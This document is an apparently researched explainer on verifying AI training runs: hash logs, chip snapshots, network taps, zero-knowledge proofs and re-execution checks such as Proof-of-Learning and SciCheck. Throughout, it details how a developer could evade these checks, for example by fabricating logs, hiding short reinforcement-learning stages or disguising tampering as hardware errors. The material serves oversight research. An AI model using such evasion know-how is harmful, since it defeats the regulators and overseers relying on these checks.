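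Let's Encrypt cites an estimate of about $10,000 a year for running one redesigned log on a single server. *Static Certificate Transparency*, by the monitoring service MerkleMap, calls the redesign a step backward and argues that Let's Encrypt greatly overstated the cost of the old logs. Whichever side is right, a log for training hashes would be thousands of times smaller than a certificate log, so cost would not stop anyone from running one.

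Keeping the log available for long enough is a harder problem. Operators close a CT log once its certificates have expired. *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* (Valsorda, 2026) describes taking one offline in January 2026 and leaving its contents available as a download. A model has no expiry date, and a regulator may ask how it was trained many years after its release, so somebody would have to keep a training log available for much longer.

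### Certificates are public and training records are secret

A website sends its certificate to every visitor, so publishing it in a log reveals little. However, Encryption Consulting warns that the logs expose the addresses of internal tools and unreleased products as soon as those tools and products receive a certificate.

To keep its training record secret, a developer would log only salted hashes. Monitors could then see how many entries there were, when they arrived and whether the tree was consistent, but they could not examine the configuration or the rewards. The developer could later reveal entries to a regulator and use an inclusion proof to show that they had been in the log since the date of the run.

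The timing of the entries could show competitors when the developer trained a model and for how long, for example if hourly entries began in March and stopped in July. The developer could hide this by sending an entry every hour, whether or not it was training, or by using a private log that only witnesses and the regulator can see. The public could not compare roots in a private log, so the choice of witnesses would matter more.

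### Nobody outside recognizes a false loss curve

Google spotted the Symantec certificate because it knew which certificates it had ordered. Every domain owner has a list like this, and the monitor compares it with the log. The comparison can expose a lie because the log and the list come from different parties.

No outside party has a record of a training run's true losses or rewards. If a developer logs an invented loss curve, a reader has nothing to compare it with, even if the developer publishes the whole curve. An expert might notice that a curve looks odd, but a careful forger could copy the shape of a real one.

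A regulator could ask outside parties what they know about a developer's training and compare their answers with the opened record. For example, a cloud provider knows how many processors the developer rented and when, and a company that sells training environments knows what it sold. These comparisons would help to find a large reinforcement learning run that is missing from the record, but checking whether a particular reward was true would still require re-execution.

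Outsiders can detect less from a log of hashes than CT's monitors can from a certificate log. They can notice a missing hour, a late entry or a rewritten history, but not a record that was false from the start.

### Who could refuse an unlogged model

A handful of browser makers could impose CT on the whole industry because nearly all visitors reach websites through a browser. The browser's check is automatic, nearly instant and free for the visitor. Google was also in an unusual position because it made the most widely used browser, ran logs and operated a certificate authority.

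AI models have no equivalent. Many people reach a model through the developer's own website or app, so the developer controls both ends of the connection. The parties that could refuse an unlogged model each cover only part of the market:

- Cloud platforms that resell other companies' models could require a series of commitments before they list a model.
- Websites that host downloadable weights could do the same, and could hash the files to check that they match the last committed checkpoint.
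- Business customers and public agencies could write the requirement into their contracts.
- Governments could make it a condition of sale, and a later section examines what legal powers they have.

A company that uses a model over the internet never receives the weights, so it would have to rely on the cloud platform or an auditor to check that the model answering its questions is the one in the log.

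A platform's automatic refusal would also provide less assurance than a browser's. Two valid timestamps show that a certificate has been made available to the site's owner, who can object, whereas a complete series of hashes shows only that the developer sent them. The developer may have done some of its training outside the log, and nobody in the position of the site's owner would notice. At most, automatic refusal could ensure that every model on the platform has a record that a regulator can later ask to open.

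### Logs for signed models and software

Software developers have copied CT's design for other purposes. Let's Encrypt gives the example of Go, a programming language whose checksum database publicly records the contents of package updates. A user who downloads a package can check that it is the same one everyone else received.

Sigstore, an open-source signing service, keeps a similar log of software signatures. A developer logs in with an existing account, such as an email account, and receives a certificate that is valid for a few minutes. The developer uses it to sign a file, and the signing program sends the signature and the file's hash to a public log called Rekor. Anyone can search Rekor for signatures made in their name, much as domain owners search CT logs.

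The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, publishes a tool that uses Sigstore to sign AI models. The tool hashes every file in the model's folder and signs a list of the hashes. A user who downloads the model can then check that nobody has altered the files since the developer signed them. Developers normally sign the finished files at release, so the signature gives no information about the training that produced them. A developer could also sign each checkpoint as it is saved, but most people don't use the tool this way.

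The IETF, the internet's standards body, has a working group called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), whose design is broader than Sigstore's. A company signs a statement about a product, such as a list of a program's components or the result of a security test. An operator called a transparency service checks the statement against its own admission rules, adds it to a log and returns a receipt containing a signed inclusion proof. The company can then give its customers both the statement and the receipt. The service does not guarantee that the statement is true.

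Each SCITT service sets its own admission rules, so one could hold training commitments. A regulator could run a service that accepts one root an hour for each registered run and rejects the entry for hour 412 until it has the one for hour 411. SCITT does not require such rules, however, and a company that registers a single statement on the day it releases a model complies fully.

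## Proposals to send hashes of training runs to government inspectors

Timestamping services and public logs accept whatever hash a developer sends them. A government inspector could check more, because a government can demand access to the computers that did the training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out a detailed plan in which the developer hands over hashes first and the inspectors decide afterwards what to examine.

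Shavit wanted governments to be able to enforce rules on large training runs, at home or under a treaty, without seeing the developer's data, weights or settings. A rule might limit total computation, forbid certain training data, cap the model's score on a test of dangerous skills, or limit the share of training steps that use reinforcement learning. The last of these is close to what the regulator in the opening example wanted to know. Shavit assumes that the developer would break a rule only if it could still appear to comply.

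### Snapshots taken inside the chip

A large model does not fit in the memory of one chip, so developers split its weights among many. In Shavit's plan, each chip occasionally records the part of the weights that it holds. The chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, does this at random moments:

1. It pauses the chip and copies the weights in its memory to the developer's own storage.
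2. It hashes the copy.
3. It saves the hash in a part of the chip that only the firmware can write to, or signs the hash and sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. In the second case the chip cannot resume work until the server has acknowledged the hash.

Snapshots have to be taken at random times because a developer who knew the schedule could load innocent weights just before each one. Chips would run only firmware that the manufacturer had signed, and manufacturers would sign only firmware that takes snapshots. Pausing one chip can hold up all the others in a run, so Shavit wants snapshots to be as rare as possible. The paper's calculations use an average of one per chip every ten days.

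Inspectors learn little from a snapshot alone, because it contains only part of the weights of an unknown model. But the training data, settings and random seed determine the weights almost exactly, and Shavit argues that finding a different training record that leads to the same weights would probably be very hard. The developer therefore has to produce a record that accounts for each snapshot.

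### What the developer reports before an inspection

The developer keeps a training record during each run. It periodically reports the snapshot hashes from its chips, along with hashes of the settings, each checkpoint and each item of data in the matching training record. It may also have to report how far the weights moved between checkpoints, which helps the inspectors choose which parts of the run to examine.

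The inspectors then pick a random sample of chips. They visit the data center or have the chips sent to a neutral site. For each chip they check three things:

- The serial number matches the chip they asked for, so the developer has not secretly sold it.
- The hashes stored on the chip match those the developer reported.
- Nobody has tampered with the parts that record the snapshots.

Physical inspection is necessary because someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its security features. Most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are hard to hide.

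The inspectors and the developer check the training record on a small group of computers that both trust and that has no outside connection. The inspectors enter the hashes and the developer supplies the data. The computers confirm that the two match, re-run some stretches of training and compare the results with the snapshots. They can also run programs that test the record against the rule, for example by counting reinforcement learning steps. The inspectors learn only whether the developer passed, and no one outside the company sees the data.

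The developer has to send the hashes before the inspectors choose their tests. If it knew the tests first, it could prepare a record that passed only those. Shavit suggests that inspectors keep some of their methods secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does when it looks for undeclared nuclear work.

A stronger version would have the developer commit to its settings and training data at the start of the run, with the chip recording the hash. The snapshots wouldn't exist yet, so nobody could invent data that leads to them. But Shavit writes that "it is not obvious how to extend this approach" to reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its training data along the way. The developer could still hash each batch of generated text before training on it, which would prevent later edits, but by then the developer would already know the model's current weights.

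Shavit also notes that a developer could evade a limit on the size of runs by reporting one long run as several short ones, each starting from the final weights of the one before. To prevent this, every run would have to start from random weights that anyone can regenerate from a short seed. The second short run would then fail the check because its starting weights would already be trained.

Shavit doesn't claim to have a secure test for false records. Researchers had already found ways to fool the best-known test that re-runs parts of a training run, and Shavit leaves a better one to future work.

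### How many chips to inspect

The number of inspections depends mostly on what share of the chips took part in the forbidden run. Take a developer with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and a forbidden run of about 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The run would occupy about 3,800 chips for 30 days, so a randomly chosen chip has a 3.8% chance of having taken part. At one snapshot every ten days on average, a chip that took part has a 95% chance ($1 - e^{-3}$) of having saved at least one. A single inspection therefore finds evidence with a probability $q$ of about 3.6%. To find evidence with probability $p$, the inspectors need

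$$s = \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-q)}$$

inspections. For a probability of 90%, that is about 63 a month.

Shavit gives yearly totals for the same probability:

| Size of the run (operations) | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> (GPT-3, a 2020 model) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 60 | 6,020 |

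The guarantee applies only to runs of at least twice the listed size. A snapshot from the first half of such a run doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped training there and stayed within the limit.

Shavit also estimates how many inspectors it would take to monitor the whole world for training runs of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

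Small runs are much harder to find. Finding a run the size of GPT-3 among 10 million chips would take millions of inspections a year. A developer that trained a model openly and then added a short stage of reinforcement learning on a few chips would have a good chance of escaping notice.

The plan also depends on things that did not exist in 2023, including a register of who owns every chip. Hundreds of thousands of chips already sold lack the necessary security features or may be impossible to upgrade. Scientists use the same chips for work such as climate modeling, and the firmware has no simple way to tell that apart from AI training, so some chips would have to be exempt. Shavit calls the paper a high-level design with open problems.

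The paper suggests that companies could already, without new hardware, publish hashes of the training records of their large runs and help each other check them. Shavit concedes that this would not prove that a company had trained no other models, but thinks it would show that the method works and help make it standard practice.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, concludes that governments could probably verify rules on AI work in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. In one scheme it describes, governments would install special-purpose checking devices in data centers and build a jointly verified data center for private computations, much like Shavit's trusted computers. Adding devices to data centers would avoid the long wait for new chips.

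### Hashing the network traffic

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published a proposal for such devices on 23 June 2026. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a system for checking compliance with an agreement between rival states such as the United States and China. The paper is a working draft, and Cankaya asks experts to point out its mistakes.

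The paper lists five rules that such an agreement might contain. One would require developers to commit all their checkpoints, and the training data used between checkpoints, to at least one independent governing body. They would not have to reveal any of it. Cankaya offers this rule only as an example and spends most of the paper on how to check what the hardware is doing. A commitment to a checkpoint comes from the developer, so inspectors need other evidence of how the developer produced it.

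That evidence would come from network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use them. Cankaya's taps would work as follows:

1. The tap copies all traffic entering or leaving a group of AI servers and hashes it in blocks, without interpreting the contents.
2. It sends the hashes over an optical fiber that splits in two, so that the developer and the verifier receive the same ones.
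3. The developer keeps the original data, or a way to reproduce it exactly. It recomputes the hashes to confirm that the tap has sent out nothing else.
4. The developer may add a list saying what each range of hashes contains, such as the answer to a particular request.
5. At any later time, the verifier chooses hashes at random and the developer has to produce the data behind them.

The tap doesn't add the time to its hashes, because someone could hide secret information in the last digits of a timestamp. The developer and the verifier each note when the hashes arrive.

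The developer opens the data inside a sealed set of computers in its own data center. At least three separate systems examine it, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They reconstruct the traffic, compare it with the developer's list, re-run the computation and check whether the computation followed the rules. Nothing leaves the sealed area unless the systems agree.

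Because the tap computes the hashes, the developer can't invent a file and hash it, as it could with a timestamping service. To create a false record, it would have to send false traffic through the cable, and that traffic would have to pass a check by re-execution.

Cankaya describes three ways in which a check can fail:

- **The data is missing or does not match its hash.** The developer has failed the check outright.
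- **Re-running the computation gives a different result.** The developer may have described the work falsely, or there may be a technical fault. Either possibility calls for an investigation.
- **The examining systems disagree with each other.** They release no result, and the disagreement itself leads to an investigation.

Cankaya leaves open what an investigation would involve, because that is partly a political question.

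### Accidental mismatches and cost

A failed check does not show its cause, which in Cankaya's examples could be a deliberate violation, a cosmic ray that flips one bit or an error in the checking software. Developers have less reason to fear getting caught if they can blame every mismatch on a fault, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every fault as cheating. Cankaya therefore wants tests to find out which false alarms are common before the system goes into use, and an agreed procedure for revealing more data step by step until the cause is clear.

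The first of the three failure outcomes doesn't fit well with this warning, because a developer whose data didn't match its hash would fail outright even if a damaged disk caused the mismatch. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping several copies of the data and regularly checking them against the hashes.

Hardware faults during the computation are harder to avoid. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang), another proposal from June 2026, cites rates of one silent error per 10,000 to 100,000 hours of work by a graphics processor (GPU, the usual chip for AI training). Training a model as large as Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, takes about 10 million GPU-hours, so an honest run would have between 100 and 1,000 silent errors. A dishonest developer could try to pass off deliberate changes as such errors,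 and the paper lists telling the two apart as an unsolved problem.

Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept the system only if it costs less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. It should also take weeks or months to install. These are targets, and Cankaya notes that nobody has yet built some of the components, such as a tap-like device that uses logic fixed in hardware to remove hidden messages from traffic.

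Training is harder to monitor than everyday use of a model. When a model answers a request, the text passes through the ordinary network connections that Cankaya wants to tap. During training, the chips mostly exchange large blocks of numbers over much faster internal connections. Inspectors would have to tap those connections too, perhaps at random, or treat the whole training cluster as one group and tap only the connections into and out of it.

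*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes the tap design that Cankaya builds on, which supplies raw evidence of how a developer used its computers. The paper explicitly leaves open which work the rules should allow and excludes computers that the developer never declared. Cankaya also treats chip tracking as a separate problem.

### The dispute over exact re-execution

Cankaya's system needs the verifier to repeat a computation and get exactly the same output. A commenter on the web version of Cankaya's paper argued that this is much harder than the draft implies, because every part of the software has to behave identically each time, including the math libraries, the communication between chips and the loading of data. A single unpredictable component or software update can prevent an exact match. The commenter expected that requiring exact repetition across a whole fleet would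 slow most ordinary work and give developers a reason to move serious projects to unmonitored computers.

Cankaya replied that models already normally give repeatable results when they answer requests, at least under fixed conditions, and that anyone can test this by running the same request twice, as Cankaya had done on several kinds of hardware. Differences between runs came from operations whose order depends on which part of the chip finishes first. To repeat a result, the verifier needs to know the order in which the hardware added up the numbers, and developers can disclose this without revealing much.

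The commenter accepted this for answering requests but not for training. Each training step depends on the one before, and training software does not give repeatable results by default. Cankaya, writing to another commenter, agreed that checking training and checking how models are used are very different problems, and suggested starting with use. Until methods for checking training are ready, inspectors would rely on tests of finished models.

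Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report exactly repeatable training of a model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100 chips, with a 1.6% to 8.2% loss of speed. But developers of the largest models often also split each layer's calculations among several chips, and the available settings that make this method repeatable cut communication speed by 64% to 89%. The paper proposes custom software to fix this. Training can therefore be repeated exactly on a small scale, but the objection still applies to a whole fleet.

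The commenter also raised the problem of false alarms. In Cankaya's system, AI programs would search the opened data for forbidden uses, and such programs make mistakes. A cheating developer might not need to avoid the random checks, because it could commit violations that look like ordinary false alarms and wait for the verifier to start ignoring them. Better hashing would not help, because the data would match its hashes.

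### Proofs in place of opened records

Shavit's and Cankaya's proposals both require a place where the developer can open its records safely. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to remove this requirement with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. Shavit had judged these proofs too slow for long training runs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that proving a training run would add about 500,000 times the computation of the training itself.

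To reduce the cost, they would prove only random samples of the calculation. The developer would still hand over hashes, and would do so in more detail than in either of the other plans:

1. Before training, the developer publishes one hash covering a description of the training procedure, the Merkle root of the data set and the root of the initial weights.
2. The auditor picks random items from the data set. The developer trains for one step on them and proves that it followed the committed procedure.
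3. At every later step, the GPUs compute the Merkle roots of six intermediate results in each layer of the model and add them to a hash chain. Network taps hash the traffic between machines.
4. The auditor signs the end of the chain and only then reveals which steps and values it will check. The developer re-runs those calculations on its own hardware and proves that they match the roots.

The network taps matter because the developer produces all the other hashes and could invent them.

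The developer can also commit to claims about the run before it begins, such as a maximum number of operations or the absence of reinforcement learning. Every later proof would then have to be consistent with those claims. A regulator could check mathematically that the committed run used no reinforcement learning, instead of relying on someone to read the settings. The developer could still copy the final checkpoint and continue training it outside the chain.

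### What the zero-knowledge proposal has demonstrated

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues present a blueprint, and nobody has run the complete system. They estimate the extra cost for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B with a budget of $100 million:

| Item | Estimated extra cost |
|---|---|
| Making training exactly repeatable | $1.6–8.2 million |
| Computing Merkle roots during training | $0.5–1.5 million |
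| Storing the weights from the last 100 steps (81 terabytes) | Less than $0.1 million |
| Total | About $2–10 million, or 2–10% |

The first figure assumes that a run on thousands of chips would slow down as much as the eight-chip experiment did. The second assumes faster code than the paper describes. The paper's version slows training by 1.6% to 3.3%, which would bring the total to roughly 3% to 12%. Neither total covers splitting each layer among chips, which would slow training further until the custom software exists.

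The proofs require additional computation. Under the paper's assumptions, checking samples from every layer in one training step would require about 2.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> elementary checks, which would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours at a combined rate of about a billion checks a second. The developer could therefore prove only a small fraction of the steps in a long run. The paper estimates the total cost of verification at a fraction of a percent of the training budget.

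Earlier systems have proved much smaller pieces of work. According to the paper's review, one proved a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. Another proved one step of a form of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights, in about 250 seconds for a model of similar size. Both replaced the GPU's rounded arithmetic with exact whole-number arithmetic, so they proved a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU would do.

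Nobody has yet proved a full backward pass, the part of training that computes how to change each weight, for a complete language model in the GPU's own arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the riskiest of their 13 open problems and say that failure would force them to redesign the system. Their first target is a model with one million parameters; Llama 3.1 405B has about 405,000 times as many. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away.

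The blueprint covers only ordinary pretraining of dense models, which use all their weights for every word. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centers, or models that activate only some of their weights at a time. A developer could use it to prove that a committed run contained no reinforcement learning, but not to prove what happened during a run that included it.

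For reinforcement learning, the paper proposes committing to the random seeds the model uses when it generates text. The model's weights and the seed together determine the text, so an auditor could check that the training data came from the committed model. This would partly solve the problem Shavit left open, because although nobody knows the text in advance, the developer could not choose it freely. The paper recommends starting with math and coding tasks, where a fixed rule or test determines the reward. If another AI model supplied the reward, the developer would also have to prove how it had trained that model.

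## Committing checkpoints at intervals and re-running a sample

Committing hashes at regular intervals doesn't show that a training record was true when the developer wrote it. An outside party can test that by re-execution, which means repeating a stretch of training from one committed checkpoint and comparing the result with the next one. The inspectors in Shavit's proposal would need a test like this, and several research groups have tried to build one.

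### Proof-of-Learning

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed re-execution as a way to prove who trained a model, for example after someone has stolen it. A company could also use it to check work outsourced to computers it doesn't trust. During the run, the developer logs the weights at regular intervals, along with the data order, data hashes and settings that Berghoff's hash tree also includes.

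The developer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and can also timestamp it. The developer can keep the data private until the verifier asks for it, because the hashes prevent the developer from switching to other data.

The verifier first checks the starting weights. Unless these come with a log of their own, they should look like random numbers drawn in the way the developer claims. A standard statistical test can detect even a little training. Of the two networks tried, one failed the test after an average of seven training steps and the other after an average of one.

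Next, the verifier ranks the stretches between checkpoints by how far the weights moved, and re-runs the few with the largest changes in each epoch (one pass through the training data). Honest training mostly makes small changes, so a forger who takes shortcuts is more likely to leave large ones. A stretch passes if the verifier's weights end up within a set distance of the logged weights.

The verifier has to allow some distance between its re-run and the committed checkpoint because two honest runs drift apart. Jia and colleagues trained a small image classifier and then repeated the training from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order. When they repeated one step at a time, the error was about 0.1% of the distance between two unrelated models. When they repeated all 78,000 steps in one go, it was more than 95% of that distance. A verifier therefore has to check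 short stretches. In these tests one checkpoint per epoch was enough, and many developers already save checkpoints that often.

Later researchers showed that a forger can produce logs that pass this check for less than the cost of honest training, as *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) notes.

### Why honest runs drift apart

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Working from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00, adds the last number and rounds to 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008 and then a total of 1.01.

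A GPU divides each large calculation among thousands of threads. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) explain in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that different types of GPU divide the work differently and take different times to fetch data from memory, so they add the same numbers in different orders and get slightly different results. These differences, called hardware nondeterminism, grow during training because each step starts from the result of the last one. With the right settings, the researchers got identical results every time on one type of GPU, but three types gave three different models. Given the same seed, some GPUs also produced different random numbers once a program asked for more than 40,960 at a time.

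Developers can remove these differences if they accept slower training. *DASH* (2026) reports that companies increasingly use repeatable training as standard practice, although it can cut throughput by up to 37.9%. The paper's method makes one compute-heavy part of the calculation up to 1.28 times as fast as the existing repeatable version.

*OPEN-1B* (2026) presents a language model whose training gives exactly the same bits on CPUs, Nvidia GPUs and Apple GPUs. The project published the data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a tool that lets anyone re-run any step on a home computer. Its core matrix calculations ran several times slower than in standard software. A verifier that re-runs ordinary training must instead accept small differences and decide how large they may be.

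### How SciCheck works

SciCheck is for research groups in which one scientist trains a model and another verifies the work. The scientist can experiment privately for as long as necessary. Once there is a version worth verifying, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The scientist posts a blueprint to a public ledger. It fixes the data set, the architecture, the settings and the training procedure before anybody trains under it.
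2. During training, the scientist divides the run into segments of 50 steps. For each segment the scientist saves the starting checkpoint, the list of data batches and the weights at the end.
3. At the end of each epoch, the scientist hashes these files into a Merkle tree and posts the root.
4. A random number that did not exist when the scientist posted the root, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain, selects the segments to check. The scientist keeps those and deletes the rest.
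5. The verifier checks each selected segment against the root, re-runs its 50 steps and compares the result with the committed end weights.

As in Shavit's plan, the commitment has to come before the choice of what to check.

If $w$ stands for the weights at the start of the segment, $w'$ for the committed weights at its end and $\hat w$ for the weights that the verifier reaches, the error is

$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat w - w' \rVert}{\lVert \hat w - w \rVert}.$$

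An error of 0 is a perfect match, and an error of 1 means the committed result is off by the whole distance the weights should have moved. A forger who skips the training and commits the same checkpoint as both the start and the end gets an error of 1. The verifier trains a reference model under the same blueprint, re-runs segments of it and sets the tolerance at ten times the largest error it finds.

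The verifier also gets statistics for every training step, such as the loss and the size of the gradient (the list of changes that training computes for the weights). Software compares these with those of the reference run and flags anything unusual.

The ledger keeps every blueprint and its verdict, so a failed attempt stays visible. The blueprint would be the most useful part for the regulator in the opening example. If a developer's blueprint specified ordinary pretraining on a fixed data set but the developer ran a segment of reinforcement learning, that segment should fail, because the verifier would re-run it on the data in the blueprint and get different weights. Nguyen and colleagues expect training on unauthorized data to fail in this way, but they tested only corrupted versions of the authorized data.

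### The experiments

Nguyen and colleagues used three small networks: one that classifies particle physics data, one that distinguishes cats from dogs, and an autoencoder trained to reproduce images of handwritten digits. They built each in three sizes, with about 100,000, 300,000 and 500,000 parameters. The study covers 2,700 training runs by honest and dishonest scientists. Of these runs, 1,080 were controls that tested how much the verifier's own training mattered.

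Some of the dishonest scientists reversed the sign of part of the gradient in every step, and some corrupted part of the training data. The others stopped training early and filled in the rest of the record with the statistics from their last real epoch plus a little random noise. The cheating affected 10%, 30% or 50% of the gradient, the data or the run, depending on the method.

| | Physics classifier | Cat and dog classifier | Autoencoder |
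|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.966 | 0.906 | 0.976 |
| Honest runs rejected | 0% | 4.4% | 0% |
| Accepted when 10% of the run was fabricated | 38% | 47% | 31% |
| Accepted when 30% was fabricated | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Accepted when 50% was fabricated | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The F1 score combines the share of dishonest runs that SciCheck rejected with the share of its rejections that were correct. A perfect score is 1, and a checker that rejected every run would score 0.40. SciCheck rejected every run with altered gradients or corrupted data, so the only dishonest runs it accepted were fabricated ones.

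Nearly all of this accuracy came from re-execution. On two of the networks, re-execution alone did as well as the full system. On the cat and dog classifier it did slightly better, with an F1 score of 0.922, because the statistical check only added false rejections.

The statistics did help against strong attacks on the gradient. One of them measures how much of the gradient points in a consistent direction. If an attacker reverses the signs of a share $s$ of the entries, the average entry shrinks by a factor of $1-2s$. The statistic depends on the square of that average, so it falls to $(1-2s)^2$ of its honest value. The check detected the attack every time when 30% of the entries were reversed, which leaves 16% of the honest value, but on two of the networks it never detected a reversal of 10%, which leaves 64%.

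None of the study's three statistical detectors was much better than guessing at spotting fabricated runs. Given one fabricated run and one honest run, each detector rated the fabricated one as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. The forgers had copied real statistics from their own training, so the fabricated runs contained almost nothing to detect. One of the same detectors identified runs with corrupted data 98% of the time on the physics classifier and every time on the autoencoder.

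The study covered only tiny models, and a stronger detector might do better. Even so, the result suggests that regulators may not be able to judge an opened log by its appearance. A developer that stops a run early, or wants to hide what it did next, has plenty of genuine metrics to copy.

### Cost and storage

For the versions with 300,000 parameters, Nguyen and colleagues measured these costs on one H100 GPU:

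| | Physics classifier | Cat and dog classifier | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training once | 24.8 s | 7.0 s | 6.2 s |
| Full verification | 51.6 s | 12.0 s | 14.6 s |
| Re-running ten segments | 0.38 s | 0.88 s | 0.34 s |
| Storage if the scientist keeps every checkpoint | 2,312 MB | 292 MB | 697 MB |
| Peak storage with one commitment per epoch | 140 MB | 60 MB | 74 MB |

Across all sizes, verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as training the model again. Most of that went to the verifier's reference run, which has as many steps as the original. This would be impractical for a model that cost $100 million to train. Re-running the segments took little compute and accounted for nearly all of the method's effectiveness. A regulator could drop the statistical check and would then need only enough honest training to set the tolerance for the re-runs.

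Committing once per epoch cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17, because the scientist can delete an epoch's unselected checkpoints as soon as the random draw is over. A later section covers the storage needed for a large run.

### How many segments to re-run

Suppose a share $s$ of the segments is false and any false segment fails when the verifier re-runs it. One randomly chosen segment is genuine with a probability of $1-s$. The run passes only if all $k$ chosen segments are genuine, so

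$$\Pr[\text{pass}] \le (1-s)^k.$$

The true probability is slightly lower because the verifier never picks the same segment twice.

If the verifier re-runs ten segments, the formula gives a forger at most a 35% chance of passing when 10% of the run is fabricated, 3% when 30% is, and 0.1% when half is. In the experiments, 31% to 49%, 2% to 4%, and none of the forged runs passed re-execution at these three levels. The highest figure comes from the cat and dog classifier, where 22 of 45 forged runs passed. In 21 of them, the draw missed every fabricated segment. In the other, the verifier drew the segment in which the forger had stopped training, but 35 of its 50 steps were genuine, and its error of 0.58 was within that verifier's tolerance of 0.65.

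To catch a run that is 10% fabricated at least 95% of the time, the verifier needs $0.9^k \le 0.05$. Taking logarithms gives

$$k \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9} \approx 28.4,$$

so 29 segments are enough. With 28, a forger would pass 5.2% of the time, and with 29 it is 4.7%. Re-running them took one to four seconds for these small models.

The length of the run doesn't appear in the formula. If 10% of a four-month run is false, 29 segments are still enough. But the number rises quickly as the false share shrinks:

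| Share of segments that are false | Chance of detection with 29 segments | Segments needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | More than 99.9% | 5 |
| 10% | 95% | 29 |
| 1% | 25% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 2,995 |

The last row applies to a short stage of hidden reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer adds 1,000 such steps to a run of a million. Only the 20 segments that contain those steps would fail, because every later segment correctly continues from its starting weights. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of these segments, the verifier would have to re-run about 150,000 steps, or 15% of the run.

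### Gaps in the SciCheck protocol

Nguyen and colleagues did not implement the ledger commitments. Their program chose all the segments at the start of each run instead of waiting for a new random number after each epoch. This made no difference in the experiments because the simulated forgers ignored which segments were chosen, but a real forger would pay attention to that.

The protocol as described also reveals its draws too early. Suppose the verifier will check exactly ten segments in a run of 25 epochs and the tenth comes up in epoch 12. The scientist then knows that nobody will check the remaining 13 epochs and can safely invent them. Keeping the draws secret until the end would prevent this, but the scientist would have to store every checkpoint until then. Nguyen and colleagues suggest checking each segment independently with the same small probability, so that the scientist cannot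 use the draws in one epoch to predict those in the next. This makes forgery only slightly harder to detect. In a long run that is 10% fabricated, a forger would pass about 5.5% of the time with an average of 29 checks, compared with 4.7% with exactly 29.

For the regulator, the most serious gap is that the segments don't have to join up. A developer could commit the segments of a clean pretraining run and then release a different model that had gone through reinforcement learning, and every segment would still pass. To close this gap, the verifier would check that each segment's end weights have the same hash as the next segment's starting weights, and that the final weights match the released model. Nguyen and colleagues leave these checks to a full implementation.

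The tolerance is also a problem. Calculations on the cat and dog classifier were not exactly repeatable, and the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 depending on the verifier's own run. At 0.84, a segment can pass even if its committed end weights are off by 84% of the distance the weights should have moved.

The study also assumes an honest verifier. It did not include forgers who design their logs to pass re-execution, a method others have used to defeat Proof-of-Learning.

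### Repeating the whole run

Re-running a sample of the training can miss a short stretch of cheating that re-running all of it would catch. Srivastava and colleagues designed their method, which repeats the full run, for a client who pays a company to train a model and later suspects that the company tampered with it. Cryptographers call this approach optimistic verification because the client accepts the result by default and checks it only if someone challenges it.

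The company saves a hash of the weights at regular intervals and builds a Merkle tree from the hashes. An auditor repeats the entire run with the same data, settings and random numbers and builds a second tree. If the two roots match, the company trained the model as agreed. If they differ, the auditor and the company compare the hashes one level down, follow the first branch that differs and repeat until they reach a single checkpoint. With 1,024 checkpoints this takes ten rounds.

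The search ends at two neighbouring checkpoints, the first of which matches while the second does not. A judge can then settle the dispute by re-running only the steps between them. A company that refuses to reveal a hash during the search fails the audit.

The search only works if two honest runs give identical weights. Srivastava and colleagues calculate with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer, which removes nearly all the small differences between runs. A few remain where results from two GPUs fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If we rounded to whole numbers, 2.4999 would become 2 and 2.5001 would become 3. The company therefore logs which way it rounded in cases near a boundary, and the auditor copies its choice. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per training step.

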